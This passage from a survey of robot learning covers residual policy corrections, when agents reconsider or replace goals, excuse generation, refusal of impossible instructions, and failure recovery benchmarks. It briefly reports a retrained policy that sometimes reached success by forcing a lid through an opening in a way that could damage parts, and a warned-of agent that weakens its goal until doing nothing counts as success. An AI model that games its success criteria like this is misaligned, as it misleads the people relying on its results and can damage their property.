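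A robot that learned the two pushing tasks from scratch also reached 100%, with about as much practice. For picking up the cube, it needed almost ten times as much. On the hook tasks, it never made real progress, because the only reward came when the object reached the target, and a robot that moves at random will hardly ever pick up a hook and drag something with it. The base policy sometimes succeeded, so the correction had some successes to learn from. Those successes don't explain the whole advantage, because when the researchers used the base policy only to generate experience for a new policy, the new policy did poorly on the noisy hook task.

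In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a physical arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. A hand-built controller moved the gripper towards the gap, and the learned correction dealt with contact and friction, which are hard to model. With the standing blocks straight, the controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials both with and without the correction. When the researchers turned the blocks by up to 20 degrees, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and in 15 of 20 with the correction. The correction took less than three hours to learn. The researchers also added a constant error to the controller's commands, and the correction learned to cancel it.

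### Why a correction doesn't find another route

If a wall stands between the block and its target, the block has to move 15 cm sideways to get past. If the engineers have capped each correction at 3 cm, the 2.5 cm correction for the heavy block is still allowed. But the base policy keeps pushing straight ahead, and a 3 cm sideways correction moves the heavy block only 2.4 cm, so the block hits the wall.

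The cap applies to each action, so seven such corrections in a row would in principle be enough for the detour, but the base policy recomputes its push from every new position and will tend to steer back towards the target. If the robot gets a reward only when the block arrives, it would also have to make a series of consistent sideways pushes by chance before it learned that the detour leads to a reward.

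Without a cap on the correction, the sum can equal any action the arm can perform, so the correction could learn the detour. Something close to this happened in a bumpy-table task from Silver's group, where the corrected robot made movements that looked like lifting the hook over obstacles and reaching around at a wider angle. But the bumps changed on every trial and the robot had no information about them, so it had learned one way of moving that worked on most tables rather than how to pick a route around an obstacle it had detected. The larger the correction becomes, the more of the task the small network has to learn, and the less the base policy helps.

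A residual correction has even less influence on the choice of goal. It improves how the robot carries out roughly what the base policy was already doing, making success more likely as the reward defined it during training. If someone has filled the target area with boxes, adjusting a push won't make the robot choose a different area.

### Corrections for large pretrained policies

Many early base policies were hand-written controllers, but recent work usually uses a network trained on demonstrations. The network's small errors tend to accumulate because a slightly wrong movement takes the robot to a position the demonstrations didn't cover, where the next movement is likely to be worse. Yuan and colleagues argue that a small adjustment is often enough to bring the robot back.

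Their system adds two safeguards to the basic method. It keeps each component of the correction between −α and α, where the engineers choose α. It also introduces the correction gradually. At each training step, the robot adds the correction to the base action with probability ε and otherwise executes the base action alone, and ε rises steadily from 0 to 1.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, pushing a swivel chair and opening a door with a robotic hand. One of their base policies was a Behavior Transformer, which chooses among groups of typical actions and is hard to retrain because that choice has no derivative. Without the correction, its success rate ranged from 15% (inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance) to 78% (opening the door). With the correction, success was close to perfect on all eight tasks. The results are averages over ten training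 runs, with 50 trials per measurement. When the researchers removed both safeguards, the correction performed poorly with this base policy. Early in training, the correction's random movements prevented the robot from ever succeeding, so there was no reward to learn from. Later, the corrections often became larger than the actions they were meant to refine.

Training for the peg task required ten million actions, which would take a physical robot more than 11 days at ten actions per second. To shorten training, some experiments on real robots have a person show the robot useful corrections.

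Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, start with a policy trained on only 20 demonstrations. While the correction is learning, a person watches the arm and takes over when it is about to fail. The person's action gives the small network a direct target:

target correction = person's action − base policy's action

If the base policy would move the robot 1 cm to the right and the person moves it 3 cm, the target is 2 cm to the right. The takeover also counts against the robot's preceding actions. The last action before it loses 0.05 points, the second-last 0.03 and the third-last 0.018, while success earns 10 points. This design has no hard cap on corrections, but training penalises large ones.

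The group tested the method on five tasks with a physical arm. They trained the correction three times per task and tested each version from the same 50 starting positions. The table also shows how well the base policy did when they trained it on 100 demonstrations instead.

| Task | Base policy, 20 demonstrations | Base policy, 100 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
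| Insert a peg, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% |
| Insert a peg, hard | 28% | 60% | 96% |
| Insert a lid, one edge first | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Route and plug in a cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 88% |
| Route and plug in a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 100% |

A person supervised the correction's training for 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on each of the others. Recording 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, so the corrected policies did better with roughly the same amount of human time.

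A correction can also make a policy worse. One comparison method, which started from 100 demonstrations and learned corrections without human help, ended at 4% success on the easy peg and 0% everywhere else. A policy trained on the same number of demonstrations and left uncorrected succeeded at least 60% of the time. Starting the correction at zero helped less than the human guidance. On the easy peg, training without the zero start still reached 100%, but took 16 minutes instead of 8. Without the person's direct targets, success was only 20% after 30 minutes.

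Another comparison method retrained the whole policy with human help. It matched the corrected policy on the easy peg and nearly matched it on the hard one, but it never succeeded with the cable. With the lid, it sometimes took a shortcut by pushing the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. The corrected policy followed the order in the demonstrations, as one would expect from a method that stays close to its base policy.

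When a robot moves on wheels, a small error in where it stops becomes a large error at the hand. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents HiRe-MoMa, a system that divides the correction between two networks. One network corrects the wheels, and the other takes that correction into account when it corrects the arms. A person takes over when the robot is close to failing, and the critic learns to rate the person's action above the robot's.

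After 25 to 40 minutes of practice per task, the robot's success rate in 20 test trials rose from 50% to 95% at putting bread on a plate and from 45% to 90% at sweeping litter into a dustpan. On a longer task, where the robot first had to fetch the bread from another table, the score rose from 22.5% to 40%, with half a point given for a successful grasp. A single correction for the whole robot scored 60%, 40% and 27.5% on the three tasks. Gong and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs, and each trial is worth five percentage points, so the smaller differences between versions may be due to chance, though chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise from 45% to 90%.

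They limit the overall size of the correction to 0.3, on a scale where each component of an action runs from −1 to 1. A smaller limit would leave some of the base policy's errors uncorrected, while a larger one would let the robot try more bad movements and would make learning unstable. The 0.3 limit worked on all three tasks, but such small corrections couldn't fix some failures on the long task. After crossing between the tables, the robot sometimes stopped where its arm couldn't reach the bread, or its wheels stuck. It then needed to drive to a better position, not just slightly adjust its current movement.

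Each of these corrections serves only one task. A robot that learns many tasks would collect many corrections, so *ResMerge* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) merges similar ones. It feeds the same observations to two correction networks and compares the direction and size of their outputs. The direction score is 1 if the corrections point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The size score is twice the smaller correction divided by the sum of both, so corrections of 1 cm and 3 cm score 0.5. The system averages each score over all the observations and multiplies the two averages. If the product is at least 0.5, it blends the weights of the two networks and trains the merged network further on both tasks.

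On a physical arm with a robotic hand, the first two tasks were to pinch a cube and an apple, and the next two were to grasp a steel cup and a plastic cup. The corrections for the two pinching tasks scored 0.81, so the system merged them. The merged correction and the one for the steel cup scored only 0.01, so they stayed separate. The corrections for the two cups scored 0.50, just enough to merge. In 20 trials per task, the two merged corrections averaged 72.5% success, compared with 78.75% for four separate ones. Zhu and colleagues give no success rate for the physical robot without corrections, so these figures don't measure how much the corrections helped.

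In simulation, average success on ten tasks was 36% with separate corrections and 78% after merging and further training. The extra training may explain some of the gain, but merging all the corrections regardless of agreement gave 21%, also after further training. The method needs a fairly competent base policy. For the largest model they tested, Zhu and colleagues used only tasks it sometimes completed without help.

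### How large should the correction be?

A low cap makes training safer, because a bad correction can move the arm only slightly away from what the base policy would have done. The robot can still knock over a glass, either because the base policy was already heading for it or because a correction moved the arm 3 cm in the wrong direction. A low cap also keeps the robot near movements that sometimes succeed, so it continues to get rewards. But corrections this small can't fix larger errors.

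The best value of α depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues found that final success was similar for any value from 0.03 to 0.1 when stacking cubes, and from 0.1 to 0.5 when pushing the chair. Values that were too small could lower the final success rate, and those that were too large slowed learning. How much the robot experiments within its limits also matters. In *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025), too much random variation caused early failures on a furniture-assembly task, and too little kept the robot from finding better movements.

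Engineers can also adjust the limits as training goes on, and *SUN* (2026) gives rules for this. If success rises and then collapses, they should introduce the correction more slowly and perhaps lower its cap. If success stays low, they can loosen the limits slightly.

Other systems vary the correction within a task. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) applies it only where the base policy is uncertain, for example because the current state is far from anything in its training data. This restriction loosens during training until the correction applies everywhere. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trains a gate that switches the correction on, and uses a person's corrections to find the few directions in which the robot needs help. A gate trained on the moments just before the person stepped in switched on in all ten new runs. One trained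 on moments when the person was already correcting the robot never switched on, presumably because the robot didn't reach such states by itself.

*FAR-Dex* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each joint of an arm and hand its own weight, which changes during the movement. In the kettle-handle grasping task, the weights were large while the arm approached and close to zero during contact. Across four tasks, with 100 simulated trials each, success averaged 90% with the correction and 74% without it. The researchers moved the objects by about 1 cm in those trials. When they moved them by up to 5 cm, success fell but stayed above 55%.

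To get past the wall, the robot needs something that changes the base policy's target. A hierarchical planner of the kind that repairs plans for a shut door could do this by setting intermediate targets. In the block illustration, it would first send the block 15 cm to the side, then forward past the wall, then back. A single 15 cm push would need a correction of 3.75 cm for the heavy block, which is above the cap. If the planner splits it into two pushes of 7.5 cm, each needs a correction of only about 1.9 cm. The robot can then make a detour far larger than its cap, if the base policy can push towards any target the planner sets. HiRe-MoMa's hierarchy divides the correction between wheels and arms but doesn't choose routes.

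### Learning between attempts and reacting within one

The success rates in these experiments were measured after training. During training, the robot attempts the task many times, and the weights of the correction change. During testing, the weights are usually fixed, so the robot no longer learns from its mistakes, though the correction can still vary with what the robot observes.

If someone replaces the heavy block with a light one, a robot that has learned to add 2.5 cm will push it 12.5 cm. The robot can avoid overshooting in that attempt only if it can detect the difference and has practised with both kinds of block. *VLaRL* (2026) gives the correction a measurement of the force on the arm, so it can respond to contact that a camera may miss. The correction learns in simulation on top of a fixed VLA, and nothing in the system learns once it runs on the physical robot. *Object-Centric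 Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) also trains the correction entirely in simulation. It raised average success over five tasks on a physical arm from 42% to 76%, without any further practice on that arm.

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a correction that keeps learning during a single attempt, for robots that develop a fault after training. When the arm keeps missing its intended path, the system increases the correction and adjusts its weights within fixed limits. Once the error disappears, the robot returns to the base policy's behaviour. The system suppresses any correction that works against the base policy, so it could lengthen a push that falls short but not shorten one that goes too far. A correction that stays large for a long time is probably due to a lasting change in the robot rather than a passing disturbance.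 The designers then use the corrected movements to train the base policy, so the robot no longer has to relearn the same correction in every attempt.

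## When should a robot give up a goal, and what should replace it?

If the cabinet is full, the robot can't get the mug onto the shelf by changing its route or moving more accurately. It has to decide whether to keep trying, and what to do if it stops. It risks giving up on a task it could have finished or spending too long on one it can't. Constantly checking whether the goal is still reachable won't avoid both mistakes, because checking takes time too.

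### When may an agent drop a goal?

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, describe an agent's commitment to a goal by stating when the agent may drop it. In the basic case, the agent must keep the goal until it believes the goal has come true or never will. If it adopted the goal for a particular reason, it may also drop the goal once it believes the reason no longer holds.

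Suppose a robot has to put the mug in the cabinet because its owner is expecting guests. It may stop if the mug is already there, if the mug has broken, or if the guests have cancelled. A full cabinet doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions, because somebody may take out a plate in an hour and the robot can't conclude that the mug will never fit. A robot that followed the conditions strictly would keep the goal and wait. The conditions also don't specify how often it should check them.

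### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers have studied how often an agent should reconsider its goal in Tileworld, a simulated grid where the agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Obstacles block some squares, and holes appear and disappear while the agent is moving. An agent that never reconsiders may be heading for a hole that no longer exists, but reconsidering after every step takes up much of its time.

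In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared several such agents in a simplified Tileworld. Cautious agents deliberated again at every time step, bold agents only after completing their current goal, and others at fixed intervals in between. As Cariani recounts in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they spent no time reconsidering decisions they had already made, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Cariani prefers to call the bold agents "stubborn", because "bold" could equally describe an agent that is ready to change its plans.

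In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complex Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more points for tiles whose shape matched the hole. A filter screened out new options that conflicted with the agent's current goals, unless an option looked important enough to override the filter. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted long enough for the agent to move 80,000 squares.

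The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. The advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Commitment helps little in a slow world because few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, ignoring new options saves more time, but the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good one.

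Pollack thus confirmed that commitment helps. In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, cautious agents overtook committed ones in the fastest-changing worlds, but in Pollack's they did not. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered on a timer, whereas even Pollack's most committed agent could respond to an exceptional option. At the fastest rate of change, both agents Pollack compared also failed at almost everything, which left little room for a difference between them.

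A simplified illustration shows how the best interval depends on the rate of change. Suppose that each check costs *c* steps, that the goal vanishes with probability *p* at each step, and that the robot checks every *k* steps. Spread over the interval, checking costs *c*/*k* per step. If the goal vanishes between two checks, it will do so about halfway through on average, and the robot will waste about *k*/2 steps. The probability of this is about *pk* per interval, so the average waste is *pk*/2 per step. In total:

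cost per step ≈ *c*/*k* + *pk*/2

The first term falls as *k* grows, and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives *k* = √(2*c*/*p*). With *c* = 2, the robot should check every 20 steps if *p* = 0.01 and every 5 steps if *p* = 0.16. So when the goal vanishes 16 times as often, the robot should check only four times as often. Even at the best interval, the robot then loses 0.8 steps for each step of work, up from 0.2. The figures for *p* = 0.16 are rough, because the formula assumes that the goal seldom vanishes between two checks.

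A cheaper check lets the robot check more often. Cariani argues that a timer is a crude trigger, because whether an agent should reconsider depends on what has changed and not just on how much time has passed. In the original Tileworld experiments, Pollack and Ringuette used a simple rule. The agent reconsidered only if a new hole was worth more than its current target by at least a set margin. It then deliberated properly, using an estimate such as this one:

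likely value = score / (distance to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to tiles)

Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 6 points. The hole is 4 steps away, and the tile it needs is 3 steps from the hole, so the likely value is 6/(4 + 2 × 3) = 0.6. A hole worth 10 points then appears 10 steps away, with a tile 5 steps from it. The new hole is worth 4 points more, so if the margin is 3 points, the agent reconsiders. But the new hole's likely value is 10/(10 + 2 × 5) = 0.5, which is lower than 0.6, so the agent keeps its old goal.

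The quick check will sometimes be wrong, as it was here. Cariani points out that if the check always predicted the result of deliberation, there would be no need to deliberate. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a competing option is good enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For example, a household robot might stop tidying as soon as it detects water on the floor, before working out whether the leak matters more than the mug.

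### From a surprise to a new goal

Once a robot has dropped a goal, it needs another one. *Goal-driven autonomy* is a procedure for generating new goals in response to surprises. As Aha describes it in *Goal Reasoning* (2018), the procedure starts when the robot observes something its plan didn't lead it to expect, such as a shut door. The system then looks for an explanation, uses it to generate a new goal, and chooses which of its goals to pursue next.

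The robot with the mug opens the cabinet expecting a free place but finds none. Somebody may have put the guests' dishes there for the evening, in which case it makes sense to leave the mug on the counter until tomorrow. Or the owner may have bought more plates, and the mug needs a new permanent place. The camera image is the same in both cases, so a robot that chose a new goal without first explaining the discrepancy would respond to both in the same way.

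Aha's group tested the procedure on a small underwater vehicle that had to survey an area and return. During the survey, a surface vessel crossed its path. If the vehicle detected only engine noise, it registered a discrepancy and inferred that another vessel was nearby, but it kept its goal. If it also detected sonar pings, it inferred that the vessel was hostile, suspended its survey goal, and retreated to a safe point. It resumed the survey once the pings stopped.

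The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in Chesapeake Bay. Even in the bay, the surface vessel and its sounds were simulated, and the designers had written the rule that made the vehicle retreat in response to pings. The trials therefore tested whether the vehicle could carry out the full cycle in water, but not whether it could find a sensible goal for a situation nobody had anticipated.

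GRIM, another of the group's programs, gives each goal explicit limits that determine when to give it up. It controls two simulated vehicles that search an airport and two office buildings after a disaster. Each search goal specifies how much of the area may remain unsearched at each point in time. GRIM also calculates how fast its chosen plan should progress, including a worst case. If the vehicles fall behind the worst case but could still meet the goal's own limits, GRIM adjusts the plan or makes a new one. If they have violated those limits, it marks the goal as failed and drops it.

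The group's largest comparison used simulated air combat. In each of 200 trials, four aircraft controlled by the group's goal-reasoning program fought four controlled by a version with simplified components. The full program won 127 trials and lost 50. It could change its goal when it expected to fail or when a better target appeared. For some discrepancies, it first looked for another plan to reach the same goal and changed the goal only if it found none. The ability to change goals accounts for only part of this result, because the simplified version also had simpler methods for predicting events and recognising opponents' behaviour.

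Sometimes several goals compete. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated underwater vehicle that has 600 time steps to search a marine reserve for places with many fish. Remoras, fish that attach themselves to other animals and to vehicles, halve its speed, and a second attachment halves it again. The vehicle must choose between stopping to deal with a remora and continuing the survey. Suppose, for illustration, that removing one takes 50 time steps. If the rest of the survey would take 200 steps at full speed, continuing with the remora takes 400 and removing it first takes 250. If only 30 steps of work remain, continuing takes 60 and removing it first takes 80. Kondrakunta and colleagues report positive results for their method of choosing, but only in simulation. The vehicles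 they deploy at sea do not yet use goal-driven autonomy.

### Replacing a goal with a similar one

A robot that can't put the mug in the cabinet may still be able to do most of what its owner wanted. *Goal transformation* turns an unachievable goal into a similar one that the robot can achieve. Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta (2017), in *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems*, represent it as a function:

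β(*s*, *g*) → *g*′

Here *s* is the current state, *g* is the old goal and *g*′ is the new goal, which may be the same as *g*. An ordinary planner, by contrast, does not change the goal.

Cox and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where an agent builds towers from blocks. It can join two blocks with mortar or stack them without it. The original goal is always a tower with mortar at every joint. The designers supply a hierarchy of relations in which "A is on B" is a more general form of "A is firmly joined to B". If there isn't enough mortar, the agent can replace "firmly joined to" with "on" in its goal.

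In one example, the goal is a tower of four blocks with three firm joints, but there is only enough mortar for one joint, so the planner finds no plan. MIDCA, the architecture that runs the agent, has a second reasoning cycle that monitors the first and treats the missing plan as a discrepancy. The second cycle then sets a goal of having an achievable goal, and meets it by no longer requiring two of the joints to be firm. The planner can now find a plan for a tower with one firm joint.

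Each block in a tower earns one point, and each mortared joint earns another. The original tower would have earned seven points, and the relaxed one earns five, or 71% of the maximum. Without the transformation, the agent would have scored nothing. In 260 runs with varying amounts of mortar and numbers of goals, agents with and without goal transformation did equally well when mortar was plentiful. When mortar was scarce, the agents that could change their goals scored higher, and the others' scores fell as low as zero.

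This is a fairly easy test for goal transformation because the designers' scoring rule already gave some value to a tower without mortar. If the tower had to support a person, one without mortar might be useless or dangerous, and the agent would do better to build nothing. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can benefit from relaxing its goal if it has a good measure of what the result is worth.

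The designers could also have built the substitution into the planner, with one method for when there is enough mortar and another for when there isn't. This would avoid the failed planning attempt, but somebody would have to write extra methods for each domain. The second cycle works with any planner, but it needs more computation because the planner must first fail or issue a warning.

Cox and colleagues leave open when an agent should change its goal rather than its plan. They warn against changing goals too readily, because an agent could keep weakening its goal until nothing was left, and then succeed by doing nothing. Yuan and Holladay's system weakened its goal once in this way, when it removed an immovable mug from its goal and put only the can on the mat. That counts as a success only if a mat with just the can on it is useful to the owner.

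### What would have to change?

A robot can keep a blocked goal and work out what change in the situation would make it achievable. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) calls such a change an *excuse*. In the paper's example, a household robot has to tidy the kitchen table but can't get through a locked door. The robot could tell its owner that it would be able to tidy the table if somebody unlocked the door, rather than just report failure.

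Formally, an excuse is a changed starting state *s*′, possibly with new objects, from which the planner can reach the original goal. The change must not alter any fact that could contribute to the goal. Otherwise, the simplest excuse would always be a starting state in which the goal is already achieved. An excuse is *acceptable* if no other excuse makes only some of the same changes.

Suppose the cabinet has two places, one holding a bowl and the other a plate. The robot could move either to the counter, but its owner hasn't given it permission. "The mug is already in the cabinet" doesn't count as an excuse. "Both places are free" is an excuse but not an acceptable one, since one free place would be enough. "The bowl's place is free" is acceptable.

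Göbelbecker and colleagues then ask whether one excuse explains another. If the robot had permission to move the bowl, it could free the place itself, but having a free place would not give it permission. Permission is therefore the better excuse, so the robot should ask whether it may move the bowl rather than ask its owner to move it. Under their definition, an excuse is *good* if no other excuse improves on it in this way, apart from circular cases such as two locked rooms that each contain the key to the other.

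There may be several good excuses, such as the robot having permission to move the bowl or the cabinet having an extra shelf. The designers assign a penalty to each kind of change, and a *perfect* excuse is a good excuse with the lowest total penalty. If adding a shelf has a higher penalty than getting permission, the robot will ask for permission.

An ordinary planner can find excuses if it is given imaginary actions that change the starting state. It may use them only before the first real action, and each carries a large enough penalty that the planner uses as few as possible. The imaginary actions in the resulting plan are the excuse. In the cabinet example, the plan would begin with "obtain permission to move the bowl", followed by moving the bowl and placing the mug.

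To test the method, Göbelbecker and colleagues took solvable planning problems and deleted facts or objects until no plan existed. A fast search that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost excuse solved most of the delivery and rover problems in under ten seconds. The storage problems it solved took from about two seconds to 13 minutes, and it ran out of time or memory on the two largest. A search with that guarantee solved fewer problems. A robot could therefore often explain a failure while its owner waits, but not in every large domain.

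### Stopping and telling a person

An excuse needs a planner and an explicit description of the situation. A VLA has neither, so researchers have looked for other ways to make it stop. One is the uncertainty check in the robot from Technische Universität München. Training that robot on the situations where it was unsure reduced the amount of training by up to 20%, according to Ralf Römer, who led the research with Angela Schoellig. A robot that asks about every mug saves little work, but the university's announcement gives no figures for how often this one stops unnecessarily or continues when it should have stopped.

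*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures this trade-off by comparing how often a robot asks for help with how often it completes its task. Its system, R2-VLA, gives the VLA relevant past demonstrations and learns to estimate how uncertain the resulting action is. Two simpler signals did worse: how much the current image differed from those in the demonstrations, and how widely the VLA spread its probability over possible actions.

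A robot's uncertainty about its next action may not reveal that its goal is impossible. A robot that has put hundreds of mugs into cabinets may be very confident about moving another one towards a full shelf. So it must also check whether the instruction makes sense in the current scene. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) is a benchmark of eight categories of instructions that a robot should decline to carry out as given. The table applies six of its distinctions to the mug. The examples and replies are illustrations.

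| What is wrong | Example | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The object is missing | "Put the blue mug away", but there is no blue mug | "I can only see a red one" |
| The robot lacks information about a preference | "Bring me my favourite mug" | "Which one is it?" |
| The task is physically impossible | "Put the mug in the matchbox" | "It won't fit" |
| The robot lacks the ability | "Check whether the tea is sweet" | "I can't taste" |
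| The instruction contradicts itself | "Put the mug away and leave it on the counter" | "Which do you want?" |
| The goal already holds | "Put the mug in the cabinet", but it is there | "It's already there" |

In most of these cases, a robot that only said "I can't do that" would be right but not very helpful. *RationalVLA* (2025) shows how a robot can learn to refuse. It combines a language model that also reads images with a policy that controls the robot's movements. The language model can output a special signal to reject an instruction based on the current scene. This keeps the robot from attempting the task but, unlike an excuse, doesn't tell the person what to change.

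A missing object is especially difficult because the robot may not have found it yet. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests robots that search buildings for an object. A language model rewrites each instruction to name a plausible object that isn't there, and a second model, which can read images, checks that it is absent. Without a way to report failure, robots may stop at a similar object or keep searching indefinitely. But if researchers only add "not found" to the available actions and train the robot by imitation, it may give up too early.

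A robot shouldn't give up a search after one look. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the blue mug is in a ten-room house, that it is equally likely to be in any of the rooms, and that the robot never overlooks it. After five empty rooms, the chance that the mug is in the house is still 67%. After nine, it is 29%. Whether the robot should search the last room depends on how long that would take and how badly the owner wants the mug. As in Tileworld, the robot has to weigh the downsides of continuing against those of giving up, but here it doesn't know whether its goal was ever possible.

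### Who decides what counts as a good substitute?

In all the systems that replace their goals, people supplied the method for choosing the new goal. The underwater vehicle retreated because its designers had written a rule for pings and given the new goal a high priority. The block-stacking agent relaxed its tower-building goals using a hierarchy its designers had drawn up. The robot that looks for excuses doesn't change its goal, but the costs its designers assign still determine which request it makes. Aha cites programs that learn which goal to select in a given state, but says that learning how to transform goals has received less attention.

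The choice of hierarchy can determine where the robot puts the mug. If the designers classify the cabinet as a kind of closed storage, "the mug is in the cabinet" generalises to "the mug is in closed storage", and the robot may put the mug in a drawer. If they classify the shelf as a kind of surface, the goal generalises to "the mug is on a surface", and the robot may leave the mug on the counter. Both classifications are reasonable, but if the owner wanted a clear counter, only the drawer is acceptable. If the owner wanted guests to reach the mug easily, the counter is better.

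Aha warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and calls for guarantees that a new goal will fit what the operator intended. He writes that most goal reasoning agents follow a person's commands and consider alternatives only when operating on their own. He also sees a use for what he calls rebel agents, which can object to a command when the person is available. Such an agent might have information that the person lacks, for example that the current plan will fail or that somebody is in danger.

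A household robot can often let its owner decide which substitute is acceptable by asking, for example, whether it should use the drawer, use the counter or move the bowl. But the owner can choose only among the options that the designers enabled the robot to generate.

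## How well do current robots recover when a step fails?

Often the robot doesn't need a new goal at all. The cabinet has room, but the mug has slipped out of the gripper, or the arm has knocked a bowl in front of it. A robot that can't recover from such events will rarely finish a long task. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the robot recovers from a fraction *r* of its failed steps. If the steps don't affect each other:

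probability of finishing = (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will finish 21% of seven-step tasks if it never recovers from a failed step, and 48% if it recovers from half of its failed steps. These figures assume that steps don't affect each other, but in practice a failed step often makes the next one harder.

Current robots mostly use one of two designs. In the first, a single vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the arm and reacts to each new camera image. This is fast, but many VLAs receive no record of their earlier attempts, so they may repeat a movement that has just failed.

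In the second design, a language model, usually one that also takes images as input, directs the controllers and can revise the plan after each step. The feedback it receives can include what the robot has tried and why those attempts failed, but each round may take many seconds.

### One replanning loop, step by step

*Cybo-Waiter* (Ren, Ge and colleagues, 2026) implements the second design on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A language model turns a request such as "Help me tidy up the desk" into a list of subtasks, each with preconditions and success conditions. A supervisor program checks these conditions against object positions from a depth camera.

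In the paper's example, the robot has to put a cup in a container. It may start once the cup has been visible for three camera frames in a row. The success condition must hold for ten frames, so a single bad image can't end the subtask early. The robot has 30 seconds and two retries.

Suppose the cup slips on the way. After 30 seconds the success condition is still false, so the supervisor marks the subtask as failed, which triggers the loop. A false precondition or an unreliable position estimate would also trigger it. The supervisor then lists the false conditions and adds measurements, such as the distance between the cup and the container.

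The robot then takes a recovery action before retrying. It can look again from another angle, locate the objects again, adjust its movement, or carry out an extra subtask. If it runs out of retries, the language model receives the conditions that were false and the measurements, and writes a new plan that keeps the completed subtasks.

The diagnosis identifies which condition is false, but not why. A cup lying 20 cm from the container, for example, could have slipped because the grip was weak or because the arm hit something. The loop also depends on well-chosen conditions. In the published example, the success condition requires only that the table supports the cup, so the check could pass even if the robot never moved the cup.

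Ren and colleagues tested the robot on tidying a desk, sorting objects and fetching a drink, with ten trials each. It succeeded in 24 of 30 trials with the supervisor and 18 of 30 without it. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. They don't report how many successes involved a recovery, and some of the gain may have come from the supervisor preventing the robot from moving on too early.

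### Starting from a failure

LIBERO-Recover provides far more data on recovery, though only in simulation. Liu and colleagues ran several models on 130 household tasks and collected 2,178 situations in which a robot had gone wrong. A model that takes video as input located and graded each failure, and people checked the grades.

Each test of a model restored the saved situation, shifted the loose objects by up to 2 cm, and gave the robot 26 seconds to finish the original task. The robot normally got ten attempts at each situation, half starting with the gripper open and half with it closed.

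Four of the six models tested were VLAs: OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.5, π0 and π0-FAST. The other two, Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy, build on networks that generate video. The averages in the table give equal weight to each model and to each of the benchmark's four task groups. The mug examples are illustrations.

| Level | Example | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the action | The mug is still where it was | 33% | 15–48% |
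| 2. Adapt the action | The handle now points away | 22% | 15–26% |
| 3. Restore the object | The mug is on its side and must stand upright | 14% | 10–16% |
| 4. Clear an obstruction | The arm has pushed a bowl in front of the mug | 3% | 0–5% |

In the largest and most varied group of tasks, no model ever succeeded at level 4. To clear an obstruction, the robot has to do something the instruction doesn't mention, and a small residual correction can't produce that action.

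The decline isn't the same for every model. On one group of tasks, Wan2-Policy succeeded in 9% of level 1 attempts and 33% of level 2 attempts. The published figures may also contain a copying error, because seven of the 16 results for π0 are identical to those for OpenVLA-OFT. Liu and colleagues trained all six models in a common framework, so the results may not hold for the versions that the original developers use.

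OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97% of the time on the standard LIBERO tasks, but averages 23% across the four groups of recovery situations. GR00T N1.5 falls from 87% to 18%. The benchmark includes only situations where a robot had already gone wrong and couldn't succeed by carrying on. Slips that a model corrected straight away are reflected only in the ordinary success rate, so the 23% isn't the share of all slips that OpenVLA-OFT recovers from.

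In one recorded failure, a robot missed a black bowl and then carried its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding the bowl. Another model kept reaching for a fallen juice container and moka pot as though they were upright. In a level 4 case, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle. The robot repeated its usual grasp, hit the bowl, and moved the objects even further from an arrangement it could handle.

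Repeated attempts can make the situation worse. Liu and colleagues compared performance before and after a failure. Averaged over the models, success fell from 38% to 5% in the group of tasks that vary the object, and from 26% to 0.3% in the largest group of tasks. Success was also lower in the period after the failure than at the failure. In one run, they saved the state once a second and restarted GR00T N1.5 from each saved point. The model could complete the task from the first two points, which came before the failure, but not from any later one.

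### Looking more often and training on failures

Liu and colleagues varied the length of action chunks, the sequences of actions a robot executes before the model uses a new image. Recovery got worse in all four groups as chunk length rose from 4 to 32 actions. At 20 actions per second, this means the model used a new image after 1.6 seconds instead of 0.2.

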